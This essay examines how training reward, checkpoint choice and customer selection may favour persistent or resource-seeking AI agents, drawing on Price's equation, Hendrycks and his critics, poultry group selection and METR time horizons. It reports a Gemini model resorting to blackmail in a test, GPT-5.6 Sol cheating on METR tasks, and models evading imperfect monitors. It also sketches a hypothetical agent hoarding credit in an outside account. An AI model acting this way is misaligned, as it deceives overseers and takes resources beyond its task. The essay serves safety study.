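# How developers and markets select AI systems for resourcefulness and autonomy

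## How choosing between AI systems shapes later ones

Developers and customers select AI systems by keeping, copying or building on some versions and dropping others according to a measured result, called the selection criterion. This may be a test score, a vote by users or the revenue from a product. Selection especially affects agents, AI systems that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code, browsing or making payments. An agent that finds the computing power it needs and tries another route when the first one fails finishes more tasks than an agent that gives up, so it will tend to be selected when the criterion is finished tasks. Many rounds of selection could produce AI systems that seek money, computing power and access as a lasting goal, or systems that are merely good at getting these things when someone tells them to.

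### Where selection happens

Most current agents run on language models. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that together turn input text into output text. Developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a reward function scores the attempts, as Hu, Ward and colleagues explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

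Selection acts on these models at three points: reward during training, developers' choice among runs and checkpoints, and buyers' choice among products.

Reward selects on the smallest scale, among individual answers. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and the reward function scores each one. The update then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so the resulting model is a reweighted mixture of its earlier behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents learn under selection, describes a coarser form of selection, in which a training loop runs many instances of one model, carries those that earn reward into the next round and drops the rest.

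During a training run, developers periodically save the model's parameters as checkpoints, which they can test, release or train further. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compared four checkpoints from one run on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The step 75 checkpoint solved 46 of 67 tasks. The step 100 checkpoint solved 52.5 on average, those from steps 125 and 158 did worse, and the team released the step 100 checkpoint. Some teams also average the parameters of several checkpoints and consider these averages as candidates. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) averaged recent checkpoints over three different windows and took the best result, which gained two to four points across 12 benchmarks for much of pretraining. The differences between candidates can be tiny. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared 22 averages with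 one late checkpoint and kept the checkpoint, which scored 77.39 on English accuracy against 77.28 for the best simple average, although that average ranked higher overall.

Customers choose among finished products and mostly see only the work and the bill. *Alignment by Socialization* describes everyday selection as a customer giving the next job to the agent that completed the last one, or a platform cutting off an agent for breaking a rule.

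### What a chosen system passes on

These choices have a lasting effect only if later systems inherit something from the one chosen. They usually do, because developers rarely start from nothing. If a developer picked the best of ten models, sold it for a year and then did start from nothing, the choice would not affect the next ten.

Of the things one model passes on to later ones, parameters carry over most completely. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the parameters the previous step produced, and a developer can start several new models from one saved checkpoint. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for a large open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The company trained two specialist "teachers" from the same checkpoint, one for agent tasks and one for safety and helpfulness, and then merged their abilities into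 the final model. Any habit already in that checkpoint could have reached the final model through either teacher.

Training recipes also carry over, even between models that share no selected parameters. After its four-way comparison, the *Fix How It Acts* team calculated how far the winning checkpoint's parameters had moved from their starting values. For a second version of the model, in a more compact number format, the team picked the checkpoint by that distance alone and ran no new comparison, so one benchmark result determined both releases.

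Later systems can inherit product design in the same way. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding software that supplies its tools and instructions, and developers can select the two as a pair. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) records an example. A blend of two trained models, with a harness kept from an earlier round, solved 12 of 50 validation tasks and became the system that later candidates had to beat. Two other blends in the same harness solved 10 and 5, and neither was kept. Buyers' choices probably influence later systems mainly through design and money. A purchase doesn't change a model's parameters, but it helps determine which company can afford the next training run and which features its rivals copy.

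Choosing an AI system can also shape later ones through training data, because developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. Reflection AI, for example, often used answers from its own earlier checkpoints. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers picked up the trait. This "subliminal learning" has limits. Anthropic reports that numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student built on the same model but not one built on Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters.

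Ordinary training data also seem to pass traits from one model to another. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* describes an experiment that fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts, varying only which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the fine-tuned model picked up two of the Gemini family's oddities. It doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviors largely disappeared when other models wrote the answers. Replacing Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date removed the confusion about the year, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The two Gemini models started from different initial parameters, so the researchers count the result as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause. A model may still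 inherit a trait even if its developer filters out the visible examples.

In a companion experiment, Google DeepMind compared Gemini models that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with the production versions, which also had reinforcement learning, and found them remarkably similar on tests of safety-related behaviour. This suggests that reinforcement learning in the latest training run explains little of the tested behaviour in Gemini models. It may still matter indirectly, because a habit that one model learns through reinforcement learning can pass to later models trained on its answers.

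### Three agents with money left over

Selection could favour several different traits that produce the same observable results. Suppose a company gives three agents $1,000 each in cloud computing credit to clean up a customer database, and each finishes on time with $400 left.

The first agent shuts down its servers and reports the unspent $400. It has shown directed competence, which is skill at getting and using resources for an assigned task while staying within the task's limits and stopping when told to.

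The second spends the $400 reserving extra servers so that it can quickly repeat the job if the company finds a fault. This is instrumental acquisition, which means getting resources because they help with some other aim, in this case a clean database.

The third agent moves the $400 into prepaid credit on an account outside the company's control, though the job needs nothing more. It does the same after each of the next two jobs. It has an acquisitive goal, which is a lasting aim of having more money, computing power, access or influence than the assigned task needs.

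The agents differ in what would make them stop. Once the company accepts the work, the agent with the reserved servers has no further use for them, but the agent with the private account has as much reason to continue as before. A test that records only whether the database is clean gives all three agents full marks. How far results can ever reveal goals is a separate and difficult question.

Instrumental acquisition can go well beyond a few spare servers, because its scale depends on the aim it serves. A system with an open-ended aim, such as making a company as large as possible, can always use more money. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reasoning about outcomes, especially in capable models, tends to lead to resource acquisition and self-preservation regardless of the final goal. If so, training that rewards outcomes could encourage a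 system to acquire resources even if acquisition itself is never rewarded and is not one of the system's goals.

### How a trait spreads when nobody measures it

Biologists have a compact formula for what selection does to a trait, which George Price published in 1970. As *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* sets it out, Price's theorem splits the change in a trait's average into selection, which comes from some parents having more offspring than others, and transmission, which comes from offspring not perfectly resembling their parents. If offspring do resemble their parents in the trait, the transmission term is zero, and as *The Price Equation Program* shows, a single covariance gives the whole change. With z for the trait and w for success, counted in offspring:

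change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

In a group of four AI models, two rent extra computing time whenever they get stuck (z = 1) and two never do (z = 0), so the average z is 0.5. Developers build three successors on one of the renting models and one on each of the other three models. The models average 1.5 successors each, the covariance between z and the number of successors is 0.25, and the predicted change in average z is 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. Counting the successors directly gives the same change, since four of the six have the habit, an average of 0.67.

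The formula does not include the developers' reasons. They may have picked the favoured model for its test scores and never noticed the renting. All that matters is that the trait and success went together. But *Price's equation made clear* cautions that not every covariance is selection. High marks on a test are not real success if nobody uses the test to choose anything, so a habit that goes with them will not spread.

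Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for reinforcement learning on language models and tested it. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then measured whether the model would follow a wrong hint. When the hints had been right 25% of the time or less, the model ended up ignoring them. One of three runs at 50%, and two of three at both 75% and 90%, produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. The covariance formula matched the measured change to within 0.016.

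In this experiment, agreeing with the user was itself an easy way to earn reward when hints were usually right. This makes it a closer parallel to resource-seeking than a trait that was merely carried along with others. The model learned the habit because it was rewarded, and kept it on questions where it led to wrong answers. The split between runs with identical settings also shows how much chance is involved. Soubki and colleagues present their equation as a way to explain changes after the fact and do not claim that it can forecast them.

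Reflection AI did attempt forecasts. Its equation for a behaviour's log-odds L is

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, g is how far its reward lies above the alternatives in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour with positive g spreads, one with negative g shrinks, and one that never appears cannot spread at all. Reflection AI fitted the constant on a single run. A matching equation for reward then predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, and the behaviour equation predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The misbehaviours it went on to suppress were matters of style, such as needless formatting, so nobody should read this as a tested forecast of goals. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors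 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

The choice of a single winner is the extreme case, in which one candidate gets all the success. Suppose developers train ten models and release the top scorer. Assume that the score and some unmeasured trait both follow normal distributions, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. The best of ten such draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations up. A candidate's expected trait is its score multiplied by the correlation between the two, so with a correlation of 0.3 the winner's trait will on average be

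0.3 × 1.54 ≈ 0.46 standard deviations

above that of a typical candidate. A correlation of 0.3 is weak: the score accounts for only 9% of the variation in the trait. About one time in three, the winner will actually have less of the trait than the average candidate.

Adding candidates increases the trait slowly. The best of a hundred is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which raises the trait by 0.75. Repeating the selection can raise it more. Five rounds of ten candidates raise it by about 2.3 if each round starts from the last winner, the trait is fully inherited, and the new candidates vary as widely as the old ones. If nothing is inherited, five rounds raise it no more than one round would.

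Real contests will often fall short of these figures. The figures are in units of the spread among the candidates, and checkpoints from one run presumably differ much less than models from rival companies. Noise in the test also lowers the correlation. In the *Fix How It Acts* contest, the winning step's score was the mean of four runs, while each of the other steps was run only once.

Developers can also select for or against the trait directly. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the domains used in training. Penalties for bad traits are less reliable because they depend on detecting those traits. Hu and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect monitor can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

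A correlation found in one training pipeline may not hold in another. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for "reward seekers", models that learn in training to prioritize whatever produces their reward over the intended task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, and the original effect did not appear.

Whether selection favours acquisitiveness therefore depends on how that trait correlates with the criterion used, and the correlation can be positive or negative. Among the three agents with cloud credit, judging by finished jobs favours none of them. A customer who compares bills will rehire the agent that returned the $400. The agent with the private account will win a contest scored by the money each one controls at the end. Only this last case fits the well-known argument that competition will generally favour the more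 acquisitive system.

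## The argument that competition favours selfish AI, and the comparison with animal breeding

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known version of that argument in 2023. He argued that natural selection acts on AI systems and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He had in mind a large and varied population of future agents, many of them more capable than people, rather than a single machine that escapes from a laboratory.

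### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems differ in their goals and in how well they plan, they inherit a good deal from their predecessors, and companies copy some designs and abandon others. Few people dispute this. The conditions are roughly the Price equation in words, and like the equation, they don't specify which traits will spread.

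The next premise is that selection will be strong. Hendrycks expects this because AI generations are short, there are many variants, and companies and militaries can't risk falling behind. A firm that still checks all of its AI's work will lose to one that stopped checking after a year without mistakes. The stakes are higher in war, where Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons and a 100% chance of losing the war without them, and who may well take the risk. He also notes that developers gave up rule-based programs that engineers could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for deep learning systems that engineers mostly can't inspect. This is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but not that they have been selecting selfish systems.

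Selfish systems would win mainly because they have more options. An agent with the rule "never break the law" can do less than an agent with the rule "don't get caught". The two may behave identically for months, but the second does better whenever breaking the law undetected would be useful. Operators are also more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to switch off than one that their daily business depends on. An agent that gains influence and resources will be better at achieving its creator's goals, which gives the creator a reason to keep it. Hendrycks doubts that the forces behind cooperation in nature will make AI systems cooperate with humans. Animals help their relatives and those who can return the favour, and humans will be neither relatives of very capable AI systems nor much use to them. A few careful developers won't change the outcome if the agents that others build outcompete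 theirs.

The argument depends heavily on the word "selfish", which Hendrycks uses for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. The information can be anything that gets copied, such as code or a design. A liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow will eat it, is selfish in this sense. So is a program that takes over someone's job, even if it has no concept of a human, and so is an AI that helps other AIs but not people. Hendrycks says selfishness need not involve seeking power or even self-preservation, because an agent can sometimes spread its information further by giving resources away or sacrificing itself for similar agents.

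This definition is much broader than having an acquisitive goal. The agent that returned its unspent $400 would be selfish by this definition if its honesty won it more work and put a human database administrator out of a job. It is therefore quite easy to show that competition favours selfish AI in Hendrycks's sense, since a trait that gets a system copied already nearly meets the definition. His alarming conclusion, that successful agents will deceive people and seek power, needs the further claim that deceit and power-seeking are the traits that get agents copied.

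### Incentives without evolution

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, raises a similar worry without a Darwinian argument. One of his premises is that people will have strong incentives to build highly capable systems that make and carry out plans and that understand what they could do with more power. He calls this understanding strategic awareness. Roughly, a system has it if it can predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and uses those predictions in its plans.

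Carlsmith's main reason is that such systems would be useful. Selling a product or running an experiment takes planning, and a system plans better if it understands who controls what. He gives two further reasons that hold even if nobody wants these abilities. Training a general planner and then adapting it may be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, including some that need no planning. Any sufficiently sophisticated system may also develop planning, even if nobody intended it to. Carlsmith compares this to a world where the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, which gives people an incentive to make flammable tables even though they only want tables.

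A monopolist building a single system for a single customer would face the same incentives, so the argument requires neither rivals nor successive generations of systems. Carlsmith has doubts about the premise, though. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a human task, and that several simple systems working together might do a chief executive's planning. Companies have since built and sold agents that plan over many steps, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2021.

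But this premise is about ability. A system could understand exactly what more computing power would do for it and use that understanding only for its assigned job. The danger arises later in Carlsmith's argument, when a system has faulty objectives and acquires power instrumentally, as a means of achieving them. He explicitly sets aside systems that value power for its own sake.

### The domestication reply

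In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give the most developed answer to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal success, but they think Hendrycks conflates two meanings of natural selection. The conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more successors than others, including dog breeding. The expectation of selfishness, however, comes from evolution in the wild, where no breeder chooses which animals reproduce. Most dogs are friendly because breeders mostly refused to breed from animals that attacked people.

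Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control over reproduction. Dogs qualify, while house cats only partly do, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems currently qualify because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine*, his plain-language account of the paper, that even a government that wants killer robots would not want them to kill their maker.

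Hendrycks had anticipated some of this. He thinks human selectors have much less freedom than they appear to. In his view, a developer who picks the most competitive model because a rival would otherwise win is just carrying out natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make products safer, and their best example is aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards and courts award damages. The security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

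The example is fair but favourable, because a plane crash is public and the paying customers are on board. An agent that quietly kept access to a system it no longer needed might go unnoticed for years, and the damage might fall on someone who never bought the agent.

The same problem affects Boudry and Friederich's answer on opacity. Engineers understand neural networks far less well than reactors or aircraft, so the selection of AI might be effectively blind. Boudry and Friederich respond that breeders shaped animals for centuries without knowing anything about DNA. That is true, but breeders selected on traits they could easily observe, such as whether a dog bites people.

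A capable AI might also work out what its selectors want and act accordingly while hiding its real aims. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish and doesn't explain how it became so. For natural selection to be the cause, deceit would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to the idea that selection creates schemers from nothing, but it is weaker against the kind of cheating that Hu and colleagues warn about, which a model with no selfishness at the start can learn when its monitor is imperfect.

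Boudry and Friederich would also expect the traits that Hendrycks fears if AI systems were to "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. An agent that earned enough to rent its own servers would partly meet this condition. Their paper sets aside instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so it doesn't address Carlsmith's argument. Boudry reports that Friederich still worries about other disaster scenarios.

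### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen made a simpler objection in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution. He noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, while Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments for a very extreme conclusion. Cowen wanted a model in which people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them and can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to results when the employer can't watch all of the work. He argued that if AI agents shirk completely under such contracts, people will stop investing in them, which is itself a form of selection. He also doubted that most people want ruthless assistants.

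Even a tiny model with customers in it is informative. Suppose that two kinds of agent compete for work, and that each kind's share of the next round grows in proportion to its repeat customers. Out of 100 jobs, the restrained agent finishes 80, and all 80 customers return. The unrestrained agent finishes 88 but breaks a rule on 20 of those, and any customer who notices never comes back. If customers notice a fraction d of the violations, the unrestrained agent keeps

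88 − 20d

customers. It beats the restrained agent whenever d is below 0.4. Say that it starts with 10% of the market. If customers notice a tenth of the violations, its share grows to about 32% after 20 rounds. If they notice 70%, its share shrinks to about 2%.

The numbers are made up, but both runs have the same agents and the same strength of competition, and differ only in how much the customers notice. Holding d fixed also favours the customers, because an agent that learns which violations people notice can lower d by itself.

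### Hens selected one at a time or by the cage

Animal breeding is a test of the domestication reply, because breeders have sometimes bred for one trait and got another. Hens that share a cage peck each other, occasionally to death, and egg producers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. A hen's egg count therefore depends partly on her cagemates. If the genes that make a hen lay more eggs also make her injure her neighbours, breeding from the best individual layers can make the flock worse.

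Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, selected whole cages instead. He housed each father's daughters together and kept or rejected the entire family based on its combined results. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. The average number of eggs per hen, including hens that died, rose from 91 to 237. Most of that gain came from longer survival, which rose from an average of 169 days to 348 and at the old laying rate would have raised the average to about 180 eggs. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

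Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe what happened when these birds met the commercial strain from which they came. Commercial breeders had spent another 20 years selecting that strain on the output of hens in single-bird cages. The results depended on the housing:

| Line | Rank for eggs per hen in single-bird cages | Mortality by 58 weeks of age in 12-bird cages |
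|---|---|---|
| Commercial, selected in single-bird cages | 1st | 89% |
| Selected by whole cages | 2nd | 20% |
| Unselected | 3rd | 54% |

In the 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens also laid the most eggs. The death rates were higher than they would be on a farm because the researchers left the beaks untrimmed and the lights bright. The commercial strain was not bred alongside the group-selected hens as part of the experiment, and two decades of commercial breeding may have changed it in other ways.

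A quail experiment avoids that problem. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, used the same statistical method to select two lines for body weight and varied only which birds shared a cage. Each cage of 16 held relatives in one line and birds from different families in the other. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection among relatives and by only 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% among relatives and 8.5% in the mixed cages, a real difference but much smaller than the one in hens. Housing relatives together works because a bird with aggressive genes then tends to live with other aggressive birds. The harm lowers its own family's weights, so the selection method can take it into account.

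Selecting for production doesn't always make animals more aggressive. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* (2017) cites work in which selection for egg production led to more dominant and aggressive hens, but also studies in which selection for body weight or efficient use of feed was associated with less aggression. One suggested reason is that hens that interact less save energy for laying.

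Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared the behaviour of all three lines. As young adults in single-bird cages, the lines behaved alike. In 12-bird cages the commercial hens fought the most and the group-selected hens the least, a difference that a breeder who looked only at single cages would not have foreseen. But when the researchers staged contests between pairs of birds, the group-selected hens fought no less than the unselected hens, and the group-selected males were more aggressive. Muir's team had named the line the "Kinder Gentler Bird", which fitted the hens' behaviour in their home cages but apparently not their behaviour in general.

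### Who can see restraint, and who pays for it

These results partly weaken and partly support Boudry and Friederich's argument. Commercial hens are fully domesticated by their definition, since people control the breeding, and no breeder was trying to produce cannibals. The strain still did terribly in shared cages, apparently because breeders selected hens without considering their effects on cagemates. Control over reproduction is therefore not enough to prevent harmful behaviour. But when Muir selected hens based on the results for the whole cage, mortality fell sharply within a few generations, and he needed neither a score for aggression nor knowledge of the genes involved.

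Testing an AI agent alone in a closed environment resembles keeping each bird in its own cage. If the score is the number of tasks finished, an agent that uses up a computing budget shared with other teams may look excellent, because the score leaves out the delays it causes them. A company could catch this by scoring the output of the whole department.

The comparison with animal breeding is less reassuring for capable AI agents. Breeders can easily count dead hens, and the hens don't know what is being measured. An AI agent may recognise a test, in which case its good behaviour could be limited to particular conditions, as it was in Muir's birds. Restraint is also hard to observe because it consists largely of things an agent didn't do. Selectors can't credit an agent for leaving money or access alone unless they know what it could have taken.

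A farmer owns every hen in the cage and loses money when one dies, so it makes commercial sense to select hens by how the whole cage performs. A company that hires an AI agent bears only part of the harm the agent might cause. It has good reason to reward restraint that protects its own money and data, but much less reason to reward restraint that protects strangers, unless the law makes it pay for the harm.

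Hendrycks and his critics therefore disagree about which traits get an agent copied, and specifically about whether the people choosing AI systems can see restraint and gain by rewarding it. Hendrycks expects competition to leave them unable or unwilling to do so, while Boudry and Friederich expect testing, regulation and customers' preferences to favour restraint. Evolutionary theory cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what particular selectors measure.

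## Benchmarks of long tasks and the persistence they reward

Developers increasingly measure whether an agent can finish long tasks. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Long tasks give an agent many chances to fail, so these tests should favour persistence, which is continuing to work after setbacks. It is less clear that they favour gathering resources.

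### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, although METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks. METR runs each model six times on every task, with tools and with limits on time and on how much text the model can process.

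Longer tasks usually have lower success rates, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. If t is the human time for a task, the curve can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success and b sets how steeply it falls. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it can be much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). A curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about one chance in four on a task that takes a person eight hours.

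When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do, so a time horizon isn't the time an agent can work unsupervised. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

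METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

### Longer horizons and less certain figures

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. Growth has sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold a year by early 2026, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*. The doubling time therefore fell from about seven months to a little under four.

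METR then began to run out of long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

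OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some of METR's test runs. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert reports that METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but judgement lags behind. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

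Even a reliable time horizon would be weak evidence of how well an AI system could do most jobs. The people METR times are new to each project, so an employee who knows the code would probably be faster. METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that software can check, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, the software's maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. But developers also use well-specified tasks with automatic scoring for much of their reinforcement learning, so time horizons are a reasonable guide to what that training selects for.

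### Why long tasks favour agents that repair mistakes

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and that any mistake ruins the task. Over 100 steps its chance of success is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Halving the error rate would raise this to 61%. The agent can do much better by noticing its mistakes and fixing them. If it repairs a share r of them, its chance over n steps becomes

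(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^n

| Steps in the task | Success with no repair | Success when the agent repairs 90% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

On ten-step tasks the two agents are about nine points apart, and a small, noisy test could easily rank them in the wrong order. On 100-step tasks the gap is 54 points. The 50% horizon is 69 steps without repair and 693 steps with 90% repair, and raising the repair rate to 95% doubles the longer horizon. A developer who picks models by their results on long tasks will therefore be selecting largely for recovery from error, whether or not anyone intends it.

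The real figures don't fit this model perfectly. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the actual figure was 25 minutes. Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, and persistence won't help an agent with a task it has no idea how to do.

In software work, an agent usually recovers from a failure through routine steps, such as reading an error message, going back to a version that worked, or trying another library. Sometimes it has to get a resource, such as a missing file or more memory. All of this is directed competence as long as the agent stays within the limits of the task.

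### How the scores influence training and release

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, as Newsroom America explains. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in horizons will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. Developers also use agent tasks to choose between checkpoints, as *Fix How It Acts* did with its command-line benchmark.

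Evaluators also use benchmark scores to assess models shortly before release. Anthropic gave METR (2026) Claude Mythos 5.1's results on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member so that METR could assess how well the model did AI research. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied heavily on a contest to train a small language model efficiently, and found the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic published METR's summary in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

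In these reviews a high score is a reason for caution, since an agent that can do weeks of research alone is also harder to supervise. Training rewards the same ability. It probably shapes the model more than the reviews do, because reward acts on every attempt, while an outside evaluator might have ten working days with a nearly finished product.

### Training a model to act for consequences

Some writers on AI risk expect long-task training to change why models act as they do, as well as improve error recovery. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next piece of text and treats the earlier text as fixed, so the model gets no credit for steering a document towards something easier to predict. Extra computing power or influence would not improve its score. It might imitate a power-hungry character, but only because such characters appear in the text it learned from.

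Reinforcement learning rewards actions for their consequences. If logging into a second server at step 3 helps an agent finish at step 300, training makes that login more likely. In a long task, unlike a one-step task, an action's value depends mostly on what it makes possible later. According to this argument, agents will shift from imitation to choosing actions for their consequences as developers spend a larger share of training on reinforcement learning, use longer tasks, and choose tasks that require more general problem-solving. Such agents will then tend to seek power, since power is useful for most goals.

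Proponents of the argument accept that there is a buffer, since pretraining comes first and may shape a model more deeply, and a decent, helpful character barely lowers a model's performance on a maths problem. But they expect developers to use up this buffer, because agents that pursue outcomes are useful for making money and speeding up AI research, and a cautious developer may fall behind a less cautious one. This resembles Hendrycks's view of competition, except that here reinforcement learning creates the trait and competition only stops developers from limiting it.

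Outcome-based training can strengthen an action nobody asked for, as long as the action helps. Whether it strengthens power-gathering depends on whether power would have helped in the training tasks, and on whether developers penalize particular steps along the way. In Google DeepMind's Gemini comparison, reinforcement learning made little difference to safety-related behaviour. This suggests a fairly wide margin before such training leads to power-gathering, though training tasks have probably not yet been long enough to settle the matter.

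### When gathering resources is worth the time

Longer tasks should also give an agent more reason to acquire resources, because it has more time to benefit from them. Someone who plans to reform a government over 30 years might sensibly spend the first five making money. Money would also help someone organizing a party for next Friday, but a new company won't make a profit within a week. Similarly, an agent with a two-hour task has little use for wealth or influence, while an agent with a two-year research project might do well to spend its first few days getting more computing power, perhaps without permission.

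A simple inequality captures the trade-off. If an agent spends s hours gathering resources and then works k times as fast, it saves time only when the task would otherwise take longer than

s × k / (k − 1)

hours. Eight hours spent on doubling its speed pays off on tasks longer than 16 hours. Eight hours spent on a 10% gain pays off only beyond 88 hours.

These are hours of the agent's own time, which may be far fewer than the human hours in METR's figures. The time it takes to gather resources matters as much as the length of the task. A person may need years to build up savings, but an agent with a company account can rent a server in a minute, and if that doubles its speed, the rental saves time on any job longer than two minutes. Even short tasks can therefore reward small, specific acquisitions. Building up general-purpose wealth probably does need long projects, unless an agent cares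 about what later copies of the same model could do with the money.

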